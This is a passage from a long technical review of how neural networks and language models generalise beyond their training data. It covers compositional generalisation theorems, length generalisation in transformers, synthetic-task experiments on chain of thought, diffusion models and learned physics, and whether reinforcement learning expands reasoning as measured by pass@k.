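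Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant prediction through the layers of networks tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs. Training tunes each layer's connections to the few directions in which the training cases vary. An unfamiliar image has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, the biases produced an output close to the best constant prediction, meaning the best single answer to give for every input.

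This result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, because a single small network can show both behaviors. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its output is 3 + 2*x*₁. In training, *x*₁ was spread evenly between −1 and 1 and *x*₂ was always 0, so the average output was 3. The output is 23 at (10, 0), which is far outside the training data in a direction that varied in training, but it is still the training average of 3 at (0, 1), which lies in a direction that never varied.

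Xu and colleagues let the inputs grow without limit. In most of Kang and colleagues' tests, the pattern of the inputs changed but their values stayed within the usual limits, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Rocha and colleagues add that many networks cannot diverge, because their outputs are probabilities or because normalisation layers keep rescaling the signal. These limits can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also saw the signal shrink in networks without normalisation and found the drift in networks whose outputs could be any number. As a rough guide, the output of a network without such limits should grow linearly when the network has a few numerical inputs and one of them goes far beyond its training range. Drift is more likely when a large input such as a photograph changes in character.

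There are exceptions even for photographs. The predictions of a network trained to guess people's ages moved towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but away from it when noise was added. The network guessed higher ages for the noisier faces, possibly because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier also pushed its predictions away from the constant.

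A network that falls back on the average has not learned anything about the new region either. Rocha and colleagues think this may be the more dangerous failure, since people are less likely to question a plausible middling number than an absurd one. But designers can make use of the drift toward the average. In one test, Kang and colleagues' network predicted the reward for each possible answer. The right one of ten labels earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The average reward for naming any particular label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages abstains. Kang and colleagues' network abstained more often as the images got noisier.

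### Combinations nobody has tried

Both of these patterns concern inputs that are unfamiliar in themselves. Recombination is a different problem, because each part is familiar and only the combination is new. Suppose a gardener finds that seedlings grow 2 cm in a week without any treatment, 5 cm with fertiliser and 4 cm with extra water. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the growth, with *a* = 1 for fertiliser and *b* = 1 for extra water, the data are

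*f*(0, 0) = 2, *f*(1, 0) = 5 and *f*(0, 1) = 4.

If the effects add up, fertiliser contributes 3 cm and water 2 cm, so both together give

*f*(1, 1) = 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

The point (1, 1) lies outside the convex hull of the other three, yet the prediction is exactly right if the assumption is. But perhaps the seedlings can make full use of the fertiliser only when they have extra water, and grow 11 cm with both. Every function of the form

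*f*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + 3*a* + 2*b* + *kab*

fits the three measurements, whatever the value of *k*. Adding the effects means setting *k* to 0. A gardener who assumes that they multiply will predict 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 instead.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a much more general version of the positive result. They consider data of the form

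*f*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) = *C*(φ₁(*z*₁), …, φₖ(*z*ₖ)),

where each φ produces one component and *C* puts the components together. In their main example, *z*₁ and *z*₂ describe the position, shape, size and colour of two figures, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them, and *C* lays one drawing over the other. Apart from some technical requirements, such as smoothness, the theorem has three conditions. The model must use the correct *C*. Every setting of each component that occurs in the test must have occurred in training, though not necessarily in the same company. The training data must also reveal each component fully. If one figure always hides part of another, for instance, nothing in the data shows what the hidden part looks like. A model that meets these conditions and fits the training distribution perfectly is also right on all the new combinations.

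In the experiments, the training images showed every version of each figure, but only alongside a few basic versions of the other. The researchers scored the models with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on new images similar to the training images and −0.50 on the full range of combinations. A network with the layering step built in scored 0.96 and 0.95. The ordinary network was large enough for the task, since it scored 0.93 after training on random combinations. When the researchers left out a range of positions for one figure, the network with the built-in step failed in exactly that range. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as another network did well without meeting them.

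Wiedemer and colleagues gave their networks the true description of each figure. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can sometimes work out the components from the images alone. The training pictures showed two balls at different heights, but never both in the upper half. A network that drew each picture as the sum of two images, one per ball, could produce the missing pictures. A network without this structure reproduced the training pictures well but could not produce the missing ones.

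The theorem covers every combination of settings that each appeared in training. It requires, among other things, that the true images are sums of separate components, that the network reproduces the training images perfectly and that the training settings form one connected region. Pictures in which one ball hides part of the other violate the first requirement. Lachapelle and colleagues also stress that separating the components is not enough. Two models can represent both balls separately and agree on every training picture, yet combine the balls differently in other pictures.

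In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked the converse question of what a system's features must look like if it does handle all combinations. They studied simple classifiers that read concepts such as "cat" or "red" off a network's features. There are 2^*k* combinations of *k* yes-or-no concepts, and one kind of training set in their theorem contains only *k* + 1 of them: a starting case and, for each concept, one case that differs from it only in that concept. The gardener's three measurements follow this plan with *k* = 2. For 20 concepts, it uses 21 of 1,048,576 combinations. For classifiers trained on any such set to get every combination right, the features must be a sum of one part per concept, and changes in different concepts must be at right angles to each other. The proof also assumes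 that retraining on another permitted set leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. They found the required structure only partly in the widely used image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Models that had more of it tended to do better on unseen combinations.

Recombination is therefore reliable only where the parts combine in reality as they do in the model, and this varies between subjects. Mathematicians can safely combine proved lemmas if they check that each one's conditions hold, because a lemma stays true whatever else a proof contains. But two medicines that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, and data on each one alone may not reveal the danger.

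Nobody can write down *C* for language in advance, and Wiedemer and colleagues say a model would have to learn it. Some newer theorems replace a single known *C* with conditions on each place where parts meet. In *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model that has seen a chicken eating rice can produce a peacock eating rice if eating works the same way for both birds. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar condition to language models, which can combine familiar reasoning steps in a new problem if the training data contain a suitable example for every new junction between them. Both results assume a particular layered structure in the data, which is hard to verify for real text.

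### Rules that agree on every short string

The most developed theory for transformers concerns whether a network trained on short inputs will be right on longer ones. For example, a transformer can use counting to recognise strings of brackets that are correctly balanced and never more than four deep. At every point in the string, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and it must be 0 at the end. A rule that allows a depth of five gives the same result on every string of fewer than ten brackets, because the shortest balanced string that deep is five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. Training only on shorter strings therefore provides no evidence about which rule is right.

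Programs that count symbols and compare the counts can be written in a small formal language called C-RASP. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised transformer learns any task with a C-RASP program correctly for all lengths, provided that the training strings keep getting longer. The theorem does not specify how long they have to get. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for networks with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, even from an upper limit on the size of the program. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any two programs give the same answer on every string, and therefore whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

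Real computers store numbers with limited precision, and for fixed-precision transformers Yang and colleagues found a length of training strings that is sufficient for generalization. This length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring the strings in compressed form.

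These are worst cases, and many tasks are far easier. Strings of modest length are enough to learn a one-layer program that checks whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s. The theory has also predicted practical results fairly well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 on tasks that have C-RASP programs, and got worse with length on tasks that don't. Combinations can be harder. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues found that transformers trained only on final answers scored near zero on sequences of familiar functions when the overall function was itself new.

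The guarantees apply to tasks for which someone can write a short program of the right kind. That is possible for brackets, but nobody has such a program for finding proofs of open conjectures, so the theorems leave open whether a language model will succeed at that task.

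## Experiments on models whose training data are fully known

People outside the companies that build the leading language models can't search the training data, so when a model solves a problem, they can't tell whether the data contained a similar one. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by making the data themselves. They write a program that generates examples, train a network on some kinds of example and test it on kinds that they left out. They then know exactly which test cases fall outside the training data, and they can make the test cases differ from the training cases one step at a time. But such data are far simpler than ordinary text, and the networks are usually small.

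### Lines, waves and sums of the two

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its connections stay as they are. Their inputs were numbers instead of words. Each training sequence had the form

*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *f*(*x*₂), …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ), *x*ₙ₊₁,

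and a transformer with 9.5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, had to predict *f*(*x*ₙ₊₁). Every sequence used a new function *f*, drawn at random from a known family. The network saw about a billion sequences.

In one test, the researchers mixed two families of linear functions with 20 inputs. All 20 inputs affected the output in the first family, but only two did in the second. Sixteen examples are too few to work out 20 unknown coefficients, so it helps to recognise when only two matter. The network trained on the mixture was about as accurate on each family as a network trained on that family alone, and earlier work had found the accuracy of such single-family networks to be close to the best possible. A network trained on only one family did poorly on the other.

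The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves. It could continue either kind from a few examples. They tested it on blends of the form

*f*(*x*) = *w* × line(*x*) + (1 − *w*) × wave(*x*), with *w* between 0 and 1.

Predictions were reasonable when *w* was close to 0 or 1, because the blend was then almost a pure wave or a pure line. At intermediate values, they were erratic and did not even fit the examples in the input. Each blend is a weighted average of two functions from the training families, so it lies inside their convex hull. The network therefore failed inside the hull of its training data, even though the image networks discussed earlier worked well on photographs outside theirs.

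The network also handled waves of fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions failed as the frequencies became so extreme that they almost never appeared in training. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one sequence in ten million had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01.

A small change to the training data repairs much of the failure on blends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two networks on multiples of sin *x*, cos *x*, sin 2*x* and cos 2*x*. The first network also saw sin 3*x*, and the second saw sums of sin *x* and sin 2*x* instead, so that both had five families. These are the average squared errors on sums after 31 to 40 examples:

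| Functions in the sum | No sums in training | One kind of sum in training |
|---|---|---|
| sin *x*, sin 2*x* (the trained sum) | 0.0394 | 0.0001 |
| sin *x*, cos 2*x* | 0.0608 | 0.0002 |
| cos *x*, sin 2*x* | 0.0470 | 0.0053 |
| cos *x*, cos 2*x* | 0.0078 | 0.0009 |
| sin 2*x*, cos 2*x* | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| sin *x*, cos *x* | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| all four | 0.1840 | 0.0007 |

The average error on the sums not included in training fell from 0.051 to 0.0017, about thirtyfold. Products were harder, and including one kind in training only about halved the error on the others after 11 to 20 examples.

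The first network's training data contained no evidence that functions can be added. The rule "every function is a multiple of one of these five" fits that data perfectly, just as "always write 0 in the last place" fitted Marcus's even numbers. Including one kind of sum in the training data rules this out, and the network can then add functions that were never added in training. This agrees with the condition in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that training must contain a suitable example for each kind of junction.

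Training on more varied tasks can also help a network generalise beyond them. According to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers trained on a narrow range of tasks learn a solution that works only within that range. When the range is wide enough, they learn one that works for the whole space of tasks.

Yadlowsky and colleagues were cautious about applying their result to language models. They tried to train a version that read the numbers as tokens, but could not reduce its error. They also noted that it is unclear what a family of functions, or a weighted average of two, would be in ordinary language.

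### Letter codes and chains of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether these steps reflect rules that a model can apply to new problems. They trained models from scratch on puzzles that apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. A model told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL should write the intermediate step NCCY and the answer CCYN.

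The researchers counted a response as correct only if all of it was right:

| Test puzzles | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs of operations seen in training | 100% |
| A new pair of operations, both seen in training | 0.01% |
| A pair that includes an operation never seen | 0% |
| Only operations never seen | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence about reasoning. "F2" is an arbitrary label, and if it never occurs in training, there is no way to learn from the data what it means, so a person would fail too.

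The result for new pairs of familiar operations is more informative. In one version, training included F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice, and the test was F1 twice. The model always wrote the correct intermediate step, but its final answer was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues think it copied the most similar familiar pair, F1 then F2. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so the rule "if F1 appears, apply both operations once" is consistent with every training puzzle. That rule turns APPL into CCYN, but applying F1 twice should return APPL, because two shifts of 13 places bring each letter back to where it started. The model evidently did not learn the rule "apply each operation in turn", which fits the training data equally well and would have solved the new puzzles.

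When the researchers trained a model only on F1 then F2 and tested it on F2 then F1, all of its answers were right but all of its intermediate steps were wrong. Every training puzzle had the same instructions, so the model could fit the training data without using them. Its answers were right only because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee correct steps, and the F1-twice test shows that correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer either.

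Accuracy depends on the choice of operations. When an operation that reverses the string replaced F1 and training included the other three pairs, between 9% and 10% of the answers to new pairs were correct.

Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the familiar length. Models trained on puzzles with one number of steps failed on puzzles with a different number of steps. Inserting a single meaningless token did more damage than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the operations mattered more than changes elsewhere in the puzzle. The failures on new pairs, however, were easy to fix with a further round of training in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples showed the new pair.

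Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why models fail on unfamiliar puzzles. It says that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. But this is only an upper limit. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows an error of up to 2*B*, which is more than the largest possible error. It is compatible with complete failure and with perfect success, so the case that models fail here rests on the experiments.

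Experiments with pictures had similar results. In *COGITAO* (2025), vision models trained on 100,000 examples of transformations applied to shapes on a grid consistently failed on new sequences of those transformations. Running a model inside a program called a harness can avoid some of these failures. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes harnesses that let a model split a long task and pass the pieces to further model calls. Each piece resembles the training data even though the whole task does not, and the system can handle longer tasks than it was trained on.

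### Pictures made of patches

Image generators can be studied in more detail, because a theory predicts the individual outputs of one simple kind. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how these networks turn their training images into new ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

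A model that did this perfectly would never produce anything new. Suppose the training images are **x**₁, …, **x**ₙ and the picture so far is **y**. The ideal next step follows the pull

Σ *w*ᵢ(*a***x**ᵢ − **y**) / σ², with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−|**y** − *a***x**ᵢ|² / 2σ²).

Here σ is the current noise level, *a* is a factor that fades the training images at high noise levels, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Each training image pulls the picture towards itself, and the closest ones pull hardest. As the picture approaches one of them, that image's weight grows, which brings the picture closer still. By the end, the picture is an exact copy of a training image. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must differ from this ideal in some useful way.

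Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two features of convolutional networks. Each pixel's update depends only on a small window around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. They derived the best result any network can achieve under these two restrictions. The formula has the same form as before, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well its window matches patches of the training images. Because the rule is the same everywhere, those patches can come from any position. The top left of a picture may move towards a patch from the middle of one training image while the bottom right moves towards a patch from another. The finished picture is a mosaic in which each pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

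The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With windows of three by three pixels, a picture is a valid mosaic if every pixel is black or white and has the same colour as the majority of its window. A picture with a black half and a white half is valid, and so is a white picture with black dots, if each dot is a four-by-four square without its corners. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has room for 25 such dots with space between them. Each dot can be present or absent, so the two training images allow at least 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, valid pictures.

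Almost all of these mosaics are far outside the convex hull, which contains only black, white and the uniform greys between them. The picture with two halves differs from the nearest grey by half the brightness range at every pixel, so its distance from the hull is half the hull's diameter. In Yousefzadeh's measurements, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about a quarter of a diameter away. Distance from the hull therefore doesn't show that a picture contains any unfamiliar pieces.

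To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, and compared the results picture by picture. They used digits, clothes, faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The median *r*² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the image collection. They had to calibrate one setting of the theory to the trained networks: the size of the window, which shrinks as the picture takes shape. For one network trained on faces, a version that keeps patches at their original positions fitted better, perhaps because eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every photograph.

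The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg even though two legs have already formed elsewhere.

This is unusually direct evidence of recombination, because the theory derives each new picture from the training patches. But the theory covers only small pictures and purely convolutional networks. Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the formula that only copies training images. In many cases, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the mosaic of patches. The theory does not explain how attention does this, and transformers rely on attention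 throughout.

### Orbits without gravity

Recombining patches can fill a picture without any knowledge of what the picture shows. A similar question arises for models that predict well, since accurate predictions need not come from the law that produced the data. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

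where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of the two a transformer learns. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its *R*² was above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the force on a planet instead, using the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

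In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of those predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

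To make that comparison fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from every test system. A small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, because heavy and light planets fall towards the sun in the same way. The masses do not change within a system, so with those two values the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance.

The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on the moves of 20 million games chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Training had rewarded the models for predicting moves, which doesn't require knowing the whole board. The earlier training still helped transformers judge which player had more pieces, which they did with 96%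 accuracy, compared with 75% without it.

The main reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), argues that the network's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this layout only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance. They entered the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

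What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result was the other way round, and *R*² for the force was about 0.999. Newton's laws explain why. If Δ*t* is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration,

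and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration.

This shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian force without having the law built in, which Vafa's result had put in doubt. But the researchers restricted the network to two positions because they already knew the form of the answer. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass. Vafa's suns had different masses, and two positions would not be enough to tell them apart. The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits better, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have picked the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents the force to do better far outside its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

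Two other papers support Vafa's distinction between predicting well and following the law. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that networks can approximate the motion of objects while violating the conservation of energy. In the motions generated by its diffusion models, energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true motions. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) notes that learned simulators often continue to follow the old law when gravity is reversed. Simulators designed to keep the force separate from the rest of the motion could handle the reversal, and some could also handle driving forces of unfamiliar strength and direction. As with the layering step in Wiedemer's networks, the designers had built in the part of the structure that made this possible.

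### From small models to large ones

Small networks trained on narrow data may not behave like frontier models, and this objection applies to all four experiments. Goedecke raises it in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* against the first version of Zhao's paper, which relied on a model with about 600,000 parameters. He thinks reasoning ability appears only in much larger models. He also argues that applying F1 and F2 in order is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake. His last objection is that the paper calls the models' reasoning a mirage without comparing it with people's, which also gets worse on unfamiliar problems.

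In their revised paper, Zhao and colleagues answer the objection about model size. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The pattern was much the same in all of them. They concede that puzzles with letters may miss much of the richness of natural language. The other two objections stand. The fine-tuned models still had to infer the meaning of arbitrary labels from a narrow set of examples, whereas people usually tell a language model in words what they want.

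Two other results suggest that broad training isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with LLaMA-3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and it too failed on sums of functions unless its new training data included a sum. Vafa and colleagues tested three large commercial models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the orbits from five simulated solar systems, with ten force values per system, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training texts must have included Newton's law many times. However, the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models could recognise which law to use. The test was also small, and later models may do better.

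The evidence that narrow and broad training have different effects comes mainly from experiments that vary the training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) held the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations of skills they covered. Covering more combinations made the models more accurate on unseen ones, but showing the same combinations more often did not. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that less varied training data raise accuracy on familiar combinations and lower it on new ones. A developer who compared models only on familiar combinations would therefore choose the one that generalises worse.

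*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) compared narrow and broad training in a test of whether models that predict video learn physical laws or only the look of motion. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than models that had first trained on other video, but they failed on unfamiliar poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle. Experiments with networks trained from scratch may therefore underestimate how far frontier models can go beyond a particular set of examples. But the earlier training may also have included similar poses and scenes, so the pretrained models' success is less clear evidence of extrapolation than it would be if the experimenters had made all the data.

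## Whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond their base training

The models that produce new mathematics start as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. During this training, a model tries each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities that the base model lacked or only makes the model use its existing ones more often.

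The scoring rule gives some reason to suspect the latter. In GRPO, a widely used method, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The update strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts gets all eight wrong 92% of the time. It can improve on that problem only through rare successes or what it learns from other problems.

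### Counting successes over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot settle the dispute, because it rises in either case. Researchers therefore use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. To estimate it for one problem, they make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

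where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts and two successes, there are 120 possible groups of three, of which 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one of them in 50% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the rates are 95% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%, because the base model almost always solves the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts.

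A rise in pass@*k* at large *k* is evidence of new ability. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model already solves those problems within 256 attempts. A clear rise has to come from problems the base model almost never solved.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six sets of problems. The versions trained with reinforcement learning solved many more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage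 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

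| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning finds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Their comparison of six training methods is less clear-cut. On the 821 problems, three methods scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts and three scored below it. On another set, MATH500, all six scored above the base model, but the largest gain was little more than a point.

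They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, raised pass@*k* at every *k* they measured. This makes sense because distillation brings in solutions from outside, whereas reinforcement learning works with the model's own attempts.

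### What can fake a difference

Guessing can inflate pass@*k* when *k* is large. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school word problems and for five of six AIME problems. Lucky answers are also much less likely in programming, where code has to pass a series of tests.

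A model can also appear to gain abilities when it has only learned to finish its answers. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that reached its output length limit in 78% of attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning was still 38 points ahead when each model had 128 attempts per problem. Test problems that appear in the training data can have a similar effect, since a model may have memorised their answers.

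The limit on answer length can even change which model does better. DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed ahead of its starting model when answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it fell behind after about 15 attempts. The starting model wrote longer answers, so the tighter limit cut off more of its answers.

Yang also checked whether the crossings in Yue's paper could be due to chance. All four models that Yang retested visibly fell behind, but for three of them the evidence was too weak to establish a crossing. For the fourth, the evidence was barely strong enough, and only without correcting for the number of models tested. The crossings may still be real, because Yang calculated that detecting small ones takes thousands of problems.

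For a cleaner test, Yang gave four trained models and their starting models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. One was ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues had presented in 2025 as evidence that reinforcement learning does expand a model's reasoning if it lasts longer and covers more varied subjects. These are the differences from the starting models, in percentage points:

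| Trained model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two losses of about two points are statistically solid, while the larger models showed no clear loss. Yang's figures imply that the ProRL model solved 11 problems its starting model had missed in 128 attempts, but missed 33 that the starting model had solved. ProRL therefore did not expand the overall range of competition mathematics problems the model could solve, but these results don't show what longer training does in other subjects. The starting model was also not strictly a base model, since it had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

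Yang found that training affects problems of the same difficulty unevenly. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems became easier on average, and the losses came from the 2% or 3% of problems on which a trained model kept returning to wrong answers. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it finished correctly in only 17% of attempts.

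These losses can persist over many more attempts. Yang trained four versions of another small model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, although only one of these crossings met Yang's strictest criterion. A version trained on written solutions instead was 24 problems ahead. The loss is real for some models, but much smaller than the gain on the first attempt.

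### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

Pass@*k* counts all new successes equally, whether they come from a longer calculation or a new idea. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by generating mathematics problems from templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from these in a known way.

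Training on easy problems often helped with harder ones of the same kind. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on problems like those in training and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. In some subjects, training did not help beyond a certain difficulty. When the model trained on the first four levels of problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

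New combinations of skills were more difficult. The researchers trained models on two skills separately and then tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on one skill involving rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. It did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials. The two largest gains on combined problems were 7.5 and 15 points.

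The third test required a strategy that training had not rewarded. In one example, the training equations had solutions that the model could find by trying a short list of fractions. The test equation was

*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0,

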